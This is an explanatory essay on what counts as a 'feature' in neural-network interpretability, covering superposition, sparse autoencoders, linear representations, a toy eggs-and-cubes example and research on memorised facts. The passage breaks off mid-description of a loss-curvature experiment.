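# What Counts as a Feature in a Neural Network: Memorised Inputs, Classes of Inputs and Intermediate Variables

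## What "feature" means and how features are looked for

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers look at the numbers a network produces between input and output, and try to describe them in terms people can understand. Their usual unit of description is the "feature". They have used that word for a stored record of particular inputs, a class of inputs that the network treats alike, and a variable that the network computes and then uses, often without saying which they mean.

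### Activations, neurons and directions

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. A typical layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of weights learned in training, and applies a nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The resulting list is the layer's activation for that input, and each position in the list is a neuron. A list of 512 numbers is also a point in a 512-dimensional space, so researchers can describe activations by their lengths and the angles between them.

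Some neurons seem to stand for one thing, but others respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves at a particular orientation, and another that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images optimised to excite that neuron show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which suggests that it isn't detecting some subtle visual property shared by cats and cars. Language models have such "polysemantic" neurons too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Polysemantic neurons also make the weights between layers harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

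One response is to look at combinations of neurons. A direction is a fixed vector in activation space, and how far an activation extends along it can encode a quantity. In a layer of two neurons, the activation (3, 4) extends 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 units along the direction (0.6, 0.8). The activation (4, −3) extends 0 units along it, even though both neurons are far from zero. A single neuron is the special case of a direction along one axis.

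### Superposition

A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, in directions that overlap slightly.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a small network that compresses five numbers, x, into two, h = Wx, and learns to recover the original five as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). The five inputs are defined as the features, and each column of W is the direction in the plane that represents one of them. The features have different weights in the training loss. When all five were active on every example, the network represented the two most heavily weighted features at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it kept four, in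 two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Rarity matters in the pentagon because features that are active together can produce wrong readings. If one feature has the value 1 and the rest are zero, reading along its own direction gives 1. Reading along its two neighbours, 72 degrees away, gives a false signal of 0.31. The remaining two directions give −0.81, which the ReLU turns into zero. A small negative bias b removes the 0.31 as well, and slightly longer vectors make up for the bias's effect on the true reading. If two features that are not neighbours both have the value 1, the reading for each is only 0.19, while the reading for the absent feature between them is 0.62, so the output wrongly shows the absent feature as the strongest. If each feature is independently active a tenth of the time, two or more coincide on about 8% of inputs,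 and the network gains more from storing all five than it loses to these errors.

Large language models may do the same, but this is less certain than the popularity of the idea suggests. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) still classes superposition in such models as a hypothesis, partly because polysemantic neurons can arise in other ways. In a simple example from Bricken and colleagues, a network with a single on-off neuron has to predict the next word in four equally common contexts, each followed by a different word. If the neuron is on for one context only, the network predicts that word perfectly and guesses among three otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it is on for two contexts, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings,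 even though nothing is in superposition.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer does hold many features in overlapping directions, someone has to find them. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Write a for one activation. The encoder turns it into a longer list, z:

z = ReLU(E(a − b) + c)

E is a matrix of weights, and b and c are lists of constants; training sets all three. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of vectors:

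â = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each entry of z is a latent. Each d is a vector of length 1 in the original layer's activation space, and together these vectors make up the dictionary. Training minimises the following quantity, averaged over a large number of activations:

‖a − â‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is a sparsity penalty, which keeps most latents at zero on any one input. The constant λ sets the balance between the two. The dictionary vectors have a fixed length because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by shrinking every z and lengthening every d, without making the latents any sparser. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer language model. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents, and they mostly analysed one with 4,096.

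The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on one input. Suppose a dictionary has six latents and three inputs produce these lists:

- (0, 1.8, 0, 0, 0.4, 0), with two latents active
- (0, 0, 0, 2.5, 0, 0), with one active
- (0.9, 0, 0.3, 0, 0, 1.1), with three active

L0 is then (2 + 1 + 3) / 3 = 2. Training penalises the sum of absolute values rather than L0 because L0 stays the same when an active latent changes slightly, so it provides no useful gradient. The sum depends on the size of the entries as well as their number, so doubling every entry above doubles the penalty but leaves L0 at 2. As a result, SAEs trained this way tend to understate how strongly a latent is active. Some later designs avoid this by keeping only the k largest entries of z for each input, which caps the count directly.

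The training objective does not depend on what the rest of the network does with the activation. Bricken and colleagues emphasise this because it lets them use a latent's effect on the network's output as a separate check. It also means a dictionary can rebuild activations accurately while dividing them up differently from the layers that use them.

### Content, vehicle and latent

The word "feature" now covers different kinds of things. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, borrow a distinction from the philosophy of mind. The content of a representation is what it is about, such as a curve in an image or a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge in a text. The vehicle is whatever inside the network carries that content, perhaps a neuron or a direction. An SAE latent belongs to a separate model, trained afterwards for another purpose, so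 it is neither content nor vehicle, but at best evidence about a vehicle.

Researchers often switch between these senses. The forum post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples. Olah and colleagues mostly use "feature" for something inside the network, connected to other features by weights, but they also describe neurons "dedicated to recognizing dog related features", and those features must be in the picture. Elhage and colleagues tend to place features in the input, such as the colour red or a dog snout, but they also call curve detectors features. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses "feature" as a technical term for an SAE unit and treats the relation between those units and human concepts as an open question.

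Separating the senses of "feature" helps because they call for different research. Researchers can ask what a network represents, which part of the network (the vehicle) represents it, and what determines the vehicle's content. The last question arises because a direction that is active on pictures of cats could represent cats or cat-shaped things. Williams and colleagues list several facts that might settle it, including the inputs that activate the vehicle, the behaviour it leads to and the training examples that shaped it.

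### The definitions in use

Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature. Defining it as any function of the input is too broad, since "cat plus car" would qualify as easily as "cat". Requiring that people understand it is too narrow, because the protein-folding model AlphaFold may rely on chemical structure that nobody has yet described. They settled loosely on a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admit that this definition is slightly circular. It doesn't specify how large the network must be, and researchers can check it only on a larger network than the one they are studying, which may not exist. Lewis Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, objects that the definition relies on the assumption that the world comes divided into such properties. It is unclear, for example, whether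 "dog" is one such property or each breed is.

Olah and colleagues earlier identified features with directions. This definition doesn't specify which directions count as features, and even a plane contains infinitely many. It also doesn't distinguish the direction along which a network writes a quantity from the direction along which a later layer reads it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that these two directions can be almost at right angles. For example, suppose a layer writes a quantity q as q × (1, 0), and the next layer reads it by taking the dot product with (1, 10). The reading is exactly q, yet the two vectors are 84 degrees apart. If both vectors had a length near 1, they would have to point in nearly the same direction for the reading to be exact.

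In work with SAEs, a feature is usually a dictionary element: a vector d and its corresponding latent. This definition has the advantage that anyone can compute such a feature, but it leaves open whether the network uses it. Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are really composed of such features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They stayed agnostic, though finding similar features in different models suggested to them that features are more than an artefact of one model. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) take a stricter view, arguing that training an SAE yields a sparse set of vectors that reconstructs the training activations but does not show that the set is unique.

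Researchers who trace circuits treat a feature as a node in a circuit, which is a part of the network's graph of computations. The graph's edges show how information flows from one node to the next. This definition at least ties a feature to what happens later in the network. But the nodes can be SAE latents or whole components, such as an attention head (the part of a language model that moves information between positions in a text), and the definition doesn't determine how finely to divide the network. Joshi and colleagues add that if removing a circuit changes the network's behaviour, this shows that the circuit has an effect on the prompts tested, but not that it is the behaviour's only source.

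The November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues has the most demanding definition. It defines a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation is "predictive of, and causally relevant to" the presence or expression of a concept. A concept is a reusable unit of information that can be identified across contexts, whether or not people have a name for it. Elsewhere, however, the survey ties features to concepts that humans can interpret, so it does not fully settle whether features must be interpretable. The causal requirement excludes directions that correlate with a concept but have no effect. It does not require that the network normally works through the structure. For example, adding a certain direction to a model's activations can make it refuse requests, but the survey notes that the model may also represent refusal in other places and shapes that nobody has found.

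### The linear representation hypothesis

Most of this work relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which Smith separated into two versions. In the weak form, some or many of the features a network uses are directions. In the strong form, all or nearly all of them are. A large enough dictionary of directions would cover everything a layer represents if the strong form is true, but might omit a great deal if only the weak form is. Smith considered the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative, and other researchers have found apparent exceptions to the strong form, such as days of the week laid out in a circle. Neither form implies that a direction means anything to a person. For example, a network might use a direction as a counter for some internal loop, and that counter would not correspond to any property of the input.

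In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 447 new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2025, up from two in 2022. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify a linear method such as an SAE. Lee and colleagues find the weak form of the hypothesis more problematic than the strong form because it is harder to refute. If one feature turns out not to be a direction, others still might be.

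"Linear" is also ambiguous. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) separates the idea that a feature is one-dimensional from the idea that features add and scale, so that two features together give the sum of their vectors and a stronger feature gives a longer vector. A circle of weekdays is not one-dimensional but could still add and scale. A feature can also be one-dimensional without adding and scaling. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes "value-coding" features, which store something like a coordinate along a direction, so going twice as far gives a different coordinate rather than the same feature at double strength.

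Whether a representation counts as linear also depends on what the researcher takes the feature to be. Lee and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Nanda and colleagues studied a small language model trained on records of Othello games. Nanda's team trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read an activation along fixed directions, to recover the state of the board. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were right only 62–75% of the time, which looked like evidence against a linear representation. But probes for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent were right 99% of the time.

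## One layer described in three ways

The results of the Othello probes depended on what the researchers took the feature to be, and the number of features in a layer does too. The same layer can have two, four or twenty features, depending on which sense of the word is used. One proposal places these senses on a spectrum. At one end, features are memorised inputs. In the middle, they divide the possible inputs into cases, as in a proof by case analysis. At the other end, they are the true primitives of the network's algorithm, meaning the variables that it computes and then uses.

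Researchers' use of the word "feature" varies along this spectrum. When asked for a definition, they tend to call features the computational primitives of the network's algorithm, and they compare their work to decompiling software, which means recovering readable source code from machine code. In practice, they often mean a salient property of the input, such as the language of a text, whose representation they can manipulate to change the network's behaviour in a sensible way. In theoretical work, they often just assume that the features exist, as Elhage and colleagues did with the five inputs of their toy network.

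Computational primitives are the hardest of these to find. A network may not implement a single clean algorithm, and researchers may be unable to recover one if it does. The clearest successes are in toy networks trained on algorithmic tasks. Even for modular addition (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock), researchers had to revise their explanation of how one layer multiplies. When an argument about features becomes confused, the proposal is to ask what computation the network carries out and which components would appear in a compact description of it that suits the purpose.

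### Eggs and cubes

Suppose a network has to name the object in an image. There are four types: blue eggs ("bleggs"), blue cubes ("blubes"), red eggs ("reggs") and red cubes ("rubes"). A researcher has twenty images, five of each type, and looks at a layer where the activation is roughly

a = c·u + s·v

Here c is the colour, +1 for red and −1 for blue, and s is the shape, +1 for a cube and −1 for an egg. The directions u and v have length 1 and are at right angles. If we use them as axes, the four types are at the corners of a square: rubes at (1, 1), reggs at (1, −1), blubes at (−1, 1) and bleggs at (−1, −1). A later layer uses c and s to select the word.

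The layer also records minor properties, such as whether the surface is furry or slightly translucent. These add a small vector r to each activation. Let r have length 0.1, be perpendicular to u and v, and average to zero within each type.

The researcher could describe this layer with two variables, colour and shape. Latents can't be negative, so an SAE would need four dictionary vectors: u for red, −u for blue, v for cube and −v for egg. Two latents would be active on each image. Alternatively, the researcher could use one vector for each type of object, pointing at a corner of the square, or one vector for each of the twenty images. In both cases, only one latent would be active on each image.

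| Description | Dictionary vectors | L0 | Sum of active latents | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two variables | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.01 |
| Four object types | 4 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.01 |
| Twenty images | 20 | 1 | 1.42 | 0 |

All three descriptions fit the data. The average squared length of an activation is 2.01, so a description with an error of 0.01 still accounts for 99.5% of the variation. To store the twenty images, an SAE would need a very finely tuned encoder, because the latent for one regg would have to stay at zero on four other reggs with almost the same activation, but the fit does not rule this out. Judged on reconstruction and sparsity, the two-variable description comes last, even though we built the example so that the network uses colour and shape. *Methodological disaster zone* says that the doubt Joshi and colleagues raised about uniqueness remains even when the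 reconstruction error is zero and the level of sparsity is fixed.

### What a trained autoencoder finds

The sparsity penalty favours the object types over the two variables, since the penalty is 1.41 for "regg" and 2 for "red" plus "egg". Demian Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, argued that an SAE could learn a single latent for a combination of features that often occur together, depending on how common each feature is and how much weight training gives to the penalty. The SAE can then activate one latent instead of two. If the dictionary is small, the SAE may even leave out a rare feature to make room for a common combination.

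*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (2024) describes an experiment structured much like the eggs and cubes. Each input had one of two x features and one of two y features. A small network compressed the four feature values into two numbers, storing the x features in opposite directions along one line and the y features in opposite directions along a perpendicular line. The researchers then trained SAEs on the compressed activations. When the x and y features in an input always had the same strength, the SAEs mostly learned pairs of one x and one y feature. Only one of five SAEs trained with the same settings learned any of the original features. When the two strengths varied independently, the SAEs learned the pairs even more cleanly, which surprised the researchers.

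Readers of the post disagreed about whether this counts as a failure. With equal strengths, every activation lies on one of the square's diagonals, so the pairs are a natural description of the data. One of the researchers accepted this criticism. Another reader pointed out that the SAE has no information about which four features the researchers started with. Its only input is points in a plane, and the plane has infinitely many possible pairs of axes.

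Limits on L0 can make the problem worse. An SAE that allows only one active latent per input cannot return the two-variable description. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) also reports signs that too low an L0 makes SAEs mix features in the language model Gemma-2-2b. Width may matter too, because a wide enough dictionary could in principle give every image its own latent.

A good fit is weak evidence in real activations as well. *StefanHex's Shortform* describes a weekend experiment with k-means, a method that sorts activations into groups and replaces each activation with its group's average. This is a strict version of the four-type description, because each activation gets exactly one entry and entries are never added together. The group averages explained 72–87% of the variance, about as much as basic SAEs but less than better ones. StefanHex took this as evidence neither for nor against SAEs.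 At least at this level of fit, adding several features and choosing one group can describe the activations about equally well.

### The unseen red cube

Predictions about new cases can separate the descriptions. Suppose that the network learned all four types in training, but the researcher has no images of rubes. The two-variable description still predicts their activation, up to the minor properties in r:

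regg + blube − blegg = (u − v) + (−u + v) − (−u − v) = u + v

The regg supplies the red, the blube supplies the cube, and subtracting the blegg removes the leftover blue and egg. An SAE with separate latents for red, blue, cube and egg would also handle the new image, because it would have learned "red" from the reggs and "cube" from the blubes, and u + v is the sum of those two vectors.

The list of types has no entry for a rube. An SAE with vectors only for reggs, blubes and bleggs, and no constant term, can at best reconstruct the rube's activation as zero. Every sum of those vectors with positive weights lies either on the line through the regg and blube corners or on the far side of it from the rube, and the closest of those points to the rube is the centre of the square, which is zero. The list of images does no better, because its closest entries are reggs and blubes, each about 2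 units away, as far as a regg is from a blegg.

The prediction is informative because it could be wrong. Any three points lie in a plane, so the two-variable description fits reggs, blubes and bleggs whatever the network does with them. The rube is the first real test. In general, four types can have activations of the form

a = c·u + s·v + c·s·w

The extra vector w is added for rubes and bleggs and subtracted for reggs and blubes. Perhaps rubes and bleggs tend to be furry and the other two types smooth, and the layer represents fur along w. The sum above then predicts u + v − 3w for a rube, which differs from the true activation, u + v + w, by 4w.

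A wrong prediction shows that the layer records more than colour and shape, but not that the network doesn't use them. The network might still predict the word from colour and shape alone, and record fur for another purpose. With w present, the four corners also no longer lie in one plane, so a dictionary of colours and shapes loses some information that a dictionary of types keeps. This is another reason why an SAE might learn object types.

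### Changing only the colour

The descriptions also differ in what they predict about interventions, where a researcher edits the activation and lets the rest of the network run. To change the colour of a regg, the researcher subtracts 2u, which changes its activation from u − v to −u − v. If the later layer reads colour from this direction, the network should output "blegg". The same subtraction should turn a rube into a blube. Other information in the layer about the image, such as a furry surface, should stay the same.

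With only a list of types, the researcher can switch off "regg" and switch on "blegg", but the list doesn't indicate that the counterpart of "regg" is "blegg" rather than "blube". To choose correctly, the researcher has to know which types share a shape, which means already using one of the two variables. A list of images has a further problem, because the twenty images may not include a blue version of a particular furry regg.

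The researcher still has to run the intervention. If subtracting 2u leaves the answer at "regg", then the layer records colour along u, but the network doesn't use that record to choose the word. In that case the two-variable description would fit the activations perfectly but be wrong about how the network computes the answer.

### Parallels in software

Each description resembles something programmers already do. The two-variable description is like recovering the variables of a compiled program. An essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability papers, explains that a reverse engineer has to decide how to divide a program's memory into variables and what each variable means. Here the activation is the memory, and c and s are the variables.

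The four-type description resembles equivalence partitioning, in which software testers divide possible inputs into classes they expect the program to handle alike and test a few inputs from each. If the network treats all reggs similarly, and differently from blubes, the researcher can check its behaviour one type at a time without going through every image.

Describing the layer as twenty separate entries corresponds to testing a program exhaustively. If a reconstructed program gives the same output as the original on every possible input, the two are functionally identical, even if their code differs. A function of two 8-bit numbers has only 65,536 possible inputs, so a computer can check them all. The twenty images are exhaustive only if the network will never see another image.

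These parallels are the main argument for keeping all three senses of "feature". Software engineers use test suites even though a test suite doesn't recover the source code. Some knowledge also has no shorter description than a list. Nobody can derive a celebrity's birthday from a general rule, so a network that gives it correctly has probably memorised it. If a researcher can check the network's behaviour over large classes of inputs, those classes may be the right level of detail even if the network runs a more compact algorithm.

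On this view, the right description depends partly on its purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi focus more on the network itself in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, arguing that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract, and that how well an explanation fits a network is well defined. The two positions are partly compatible, because a researcher's purpose can determine how much detail to include but doesn't change the network's output after someone subtracts 2u.

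### A spectrum or different kinds of thing

Calling this a spectrum may hide differences in kind. Going from twenty images to four types is a matter of degree, because it only requires merging entries, and the researcher could stop at any point. Further merging does not produce the two variables. If the researcher merges reggs with rubes and bleggs with blubes, the list has two entries, "red" and "blue", and no longer records shape. Getting the two variables requires dividing the same images in two separate ways, with a rule for combining the divisions.

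Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, offers some support for this objection by distinguishing feature combination from feature recall. In feature combination, a network builds new features from existing ones. In feature recall, it retrieves stored information, scaled by the input activations. If these are different operations, a memorised fact is not just a very narrow case of a computed variable.

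The distinction can be hard to apply, however. Suppose the later layer scores "rube" as c + s, "regg" as c − s, "blube" as −c + s and "blegg" as −c − s. A rube gets the scores 2, 0, 0 and −2, so the network picks the right word. The layer can be read as doing combination, since the score for "rube" combines red with cube. The same weights can equally be read as storing one list of scores for colour, (1, 1, −1, −1), and another for shape, (1, −1, 1, −1), with the layer retrieving both and scaling them by c and s.

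Types and variables can also be seen as two ends of a continuum. When w is zero, the four types form a flat square and the prediction for the unseen rube is exact. As w grows, the square bends out of its plane. When w is as long as u and v, and at right angles to both, the four types are the corners of a regular tetrahedron. Every type is then 2.83 units from every other, so a regg is no more similar to a rube than to a blube. The two-variable prediction for the rube is off by 4 units, which is worse than guessing any of the three known types. If trained networks often fall between the square and the tetrahedron, it is fair to call the relation a "spectrum". If they cluster near the two extremes, the objection is stronger.

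## Features as memorised inputs

The researcher's list of the twenty individual egg and cube images matched the network's activations but not how it chose its answer. But some networks do store individual inputs. A datapoint feature is one that responds to only a single training example.

### Lists that fit any network

A list of inputs and outputs is not evidence of memorisation, because such a list exists for every network. Google DeepMind's interpretability team explains why in a series of posts on how language models recall facts. Take a neuron whose activation is 3 for the name LeBron James, 1 for Aaron Judge, and so on through a finite set of names. The neuron is then exactly equal to

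3 × (input is LeBron James) + 1 × (input is Aaron Judge) + …

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. Researchers can write out every neuron in this way, including those in a network that has learned a general rule. For example, a neuron that detects vertical edges also has a list of images and activations. But "active when there is a vertical edge on the left" is much shorter than the list, and it covers images that are not on it.

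The team therefore defines memorisation by the task. In a pure memorisation task, past examples don't help with new ones, except by showing how common each answer is. A network that succeeds at such a task must have stored the answers somehow, but it may not have stored each one along its own direction. Evidence of memorisation is therefore not enough to show that a network has datapoint features.

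### A toy network that stores its training examples

The clearest datapoint features come from a toy network in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023). Like the networks of Elhage and colleagues, it compresses an input x into h = Wx and rebuilds it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). The earlier networks had unlimited training data, while this one had a fixed set of T examples. Each example had 10,000 features, and each feature was zero with probability 0.999 and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1, so about ten were active at a time. The researchers scaled every example to length 1, and the compressed activation h had only two dimensions.

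The columns of W show where the network puts each of the 10,000 features. When the number of training examples, T, was small, these columns formed a messy scatter, but the activations of the training examples formed a regular polygon with T corners, with a separate direction for each example.

The ReLU lets the network keep so many examples apart in a plane. Suppose that twelve examples have no active features in common, and that the network places them like the hours on a clock, 2.73 units from the centre. The dot product of an example's activation with itself is 7.46. With either neighbour's activation it is 6.46, and with all the others it is lower. When the network processes the three o'clock example, Wᵀh gives that example's features at 7.46 times their true values, and the features of the two and four o'clock examples at 6.46 times the values they have in those examples. The bias b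 then subtracts 6.46 times each feature's value in its own example. This leaves the three o'clock features exactly right and all others at or below zero, and the ReLU turns the negative ones into zero. With unlimited numerical precision, this works for any number of non-overlapping examples, but the more there are, the further from the centre they have to be. A hundred examples would have to be 22.5 units away.

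To measure how much of the plane each example has to itself, Henighan and colleagues defined its dimensionality as

D = ‖h‖² / Σⱼ (ĥ · hⱼ)²

where ĥ is h scaled to length 1 and the sum runs over all training examples, including the example itself. An example at right angles to all the others has a dimensionality of 1. In a regular polygon with T corners, the squared cosines add up to T/2, so each example has a dimensionality of 2/T. The trained networks matched this value when T was small.

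When T was large, the network instead arranged five of the 10,000 features in a pentagon and barely represented the rest. Each of the five had a dimensionality somewhat below 2/5, because the other 9,995 also took up a little of the plane. The position of each example depended on which of the five features it contained, so individual examples no longer had their own directions.

Between these extremes, neither the examples nor the features formed a clean pattern, and the loss on new examples rose before it fell. This is double descent, in which a network gets worse and then better as its size or the amount of data increases. The researchers averaged over four randomly drawn datasets at each size, so the rise was not due to one unusual dataset.

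With very little data, memorising is a reasonable solution. If 10,000 features produced twelve non-overlapping examples, twelve features that each consist of a whole example would explain the data equally well. Only new examples can distinguish the two explanations.

### Replications and repeated examples

Alongside the paper, Henighan and colleagues published comments from two outside researchers who had repeated the experiment. Adam Jermyn found the same three regimes, but his networks learned general features from about 20,000 examples rather than 5,000, and nobody could explain the difference. Marius Hobbhahn used a tenth as many features, made each ten times as common, and still found double descent. He also found it with other loss functions and with an extra ReLU between the layers.

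Jermyn then tested what determines when general features form. The transition depended on how often features occurred. Networks learned general features once each feature had appeared roughly ten times in the data, which takes about 10,000 examples if a feature is active once in a thousand. This pattern was less regular in networks with more hidden dimensions. Changing weight decay, a training penalty on large weights that might have stopped the polygon from growing, did not move the transition.

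In another experiment, Jermyn trained a network on 30,000 examples, enough for it to learn general features, but included one example five times. The network learned four general features and stored the repeated example where the fifth would normally have been. So datapoint features and general features can coexist in a network and compete for space.

### The correction and the clusters

The researchers worried about the messy middle regime because they were not sure that features in superposition could explain it. In July 2023, Anthropic reported that it was an artefact of failed optimisation. Jermyn, Olah and Henighan trained with a variety of learning rates and found better solutions that the original runs had missed. Memorising gave the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples, when each feature had appeared about 500 times. Beyond that, general features gave a lower loss, and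 the change between the two solutions was abrupt.

At 20,000 examples, a network with a pentagon of general features had missed a memorising solution that fitted its training data better. Jermyn's figure of ten appearances is therefore probably the point when training finds general features, not when they become the best fit. Anthropic's researchers expect training to miss better solutions much less often in realistic models, because optimisation is hard in a network with so few hidden dimensions.

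The memorising solutions also changed as the dataset grew. With up to about 1,000 examples, the network stored each one separately. From there to 500,000, it increasingly stored clusters of related examples. Any two examples share an active feature about 1% of the time, so a typical example overlaps with one other in a set of 100 and about ten in a set of 1,000. The clock arrangement only works if the examples have no active features in common. If two share a feature, that feature's column in W has to serve both, so processing one partly reproduces the other. Placing related examples close together makes these errors less harmful.

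A cluster responds to several inputs that have something in common, so it is a class of inputs rather than a datapoint feature. A new example with the same shared feature would probably land near the cluster, so the network would start to generalise a little while still memorising. In this toy network, memorised inputs and classes of inputs therefore differ by degree, as the idea of a spectrum suggests. The step from clusters to general features, however, is a jump between two separate solutions, which gives some support to the objection that variables are a different kind of thing.

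### Facts with no shorter rule

Language models have to memorise some facts however much data they see. *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025) uses 10,000 invented people, each with a birth date drawn at random from 200 years, 12 months and 28 days. There are 67,200 possible dates, so each person's date takes about 16 bits to specify. All 10,000 take about 160,000 bits, and no rule can shorten the list because the dates are random. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses similar invented biographies, and measures what a model has stored by how well it predicts the words that give the date, birthplace or employer.

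A network could store such facts in a literal table, most likely in its MLP layers, which process each position in a text separately. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reviews evidence that factual recall happens mainly in these layers. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) includes a proof that one MLP layer can perform this recall, using three neurons for each pairing of a subject with a possible answer. The correct answer gets a score of 4 and each wrong answer gets a score of 1. With 1,500 subjects and three possible answers, this design needs 13,500 neurons.

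Trained models don't seem to be so orderly. The Google DeepMind team studied how the language model Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport each of 1,500 athletes plays. They narrowed the lookup down to five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons, but could not explain how those layers worked.

They argue that this failure is partly to be expected. In a pure memorisation task, no general property of the input helps to determine the answer, so the intermediate steps can only represent irrelevant properties, such as whether the athlete's first name is George, or arbitrary mixtures of individual athletes. If so, there are no meaningful intermediate variables to find, and the full list of names and sports is the best available explanation. The argument does not rule out other kinds of structure, such as many neurons each providing weak evidence for an answer, which the network adds up. The team considered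 this possibility but saw no efficient way to search through all such hypotheses.

Many real facts are also partly predictable. A surname gives some information about an athlete's sport, and most English plurals add an "s", though "children" has to be memorised. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, analyse this mixture mathematically. In their model, a fixed rule determines most of the training labels, and the rest are random. They show that a single network with enough spare parameters can learn the rule and store the exceptions. However, the penalty on large weights that works best for learning the rule may stop the network from storing some of the exceptions.

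### How much a model can memorise

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured memorisation in bits. Their method relies on the link between prediction and compression. If a model gives a text the probability p, a suitable code can store the text in about −log₂ p bits. They compare the trained model with a reference model that represents only the general patterns in the data:

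unintended memorisation = bits needed with the reference model − bits needed with both models

This excludes anything the model could have worked out. If a model correctly completes "2¹⁰⁰ =", a reference model that can do arithmetic would save just as many bits, so the answer doesn't count as memorised.

The researchers trained small models on random sequences to rule out generalisation. Each sequence had 64 tokens (the units of text that a language model reads). Tokens were drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each carried 11 bits and a full sequence carried 704 bits. The models had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. They memorised small datasets completely, but as the datasets grew, the total amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to 35,700 sequences. Switching from 16-bit to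 32-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so the models used little of the extra precision for storage. If the same rate applied to facts, storing the 10,000 random birth dates would take about 45,000 parameters.

Other experiments give different rates. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, based on invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits for another family of small models trained on random labels. The capacity evidently depends on the model, the data and the training.

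Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, suspect that earlier studies trained their models too briefly and tuned them too little. They trained one-layer models on up to 49,920 random facts, showing each fact up to 40,000 times, and searched for the narrowest model that recalled every one. The required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. But width doesn't measure the number of entries in the embedding table, which holds a vector for every person, place or relation. In these experiments the table grew with the number of facts, so the total number of parameters did too, and some of the stored information may be in the table.

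Morris and colleagues found double descent on real text, similar to that in the toy network. It began when the information in the dataset exceeded the model's capacity. They suggest that a model without enough room for every example has to share information between examples, and that this sharing makes the model generalise.

They also found that a model's ability to recite a training text is weak evidence that it memorised the text. They removed duplicates from the data and tested whether models could continue texts from their opening tokens. With large enough training sets, the models succeeded about as often on texts they had never seen as on their training texts. The capacity figure also does not show how a model stores what it has memorised. A model could use one direction for each sequence or spread every sequence over all its weights.

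### Separating memories from general abilities

If memorised content is stored separately in the weights, researchers should be able to remove it and leave everything else intact. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried this with the 7-billion-parameter language model OLMo-2.

Loss curvature measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values in a given direction. For a single memorised example, the curvature can be very high in some directions, but few other examples depend on those directions. If one example in 10,000 has a curvature of 100 along a direction and the others have none, the average is 0.01, compared with 1 for a direction along which every example has a curvature of 1. Memorised content should therefore be in directions that are flat on average.

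The researchers ran about 20 million tokens through the model and recorded the activations entering each weight matrix W and the gradients at its output. From these they calculated the main directions of the activations, vⱼ, with strengths μⱼ, and the main directions of the gradients, uᵢ, with strengths λᵢ. They then rewrote the matrix as a sum:

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

Each term has an average curvature of about λᵢμⱼ. In three of the model's 32 MLP layers, the researchers kept just enough of the highest-curvature terms to make up 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest.

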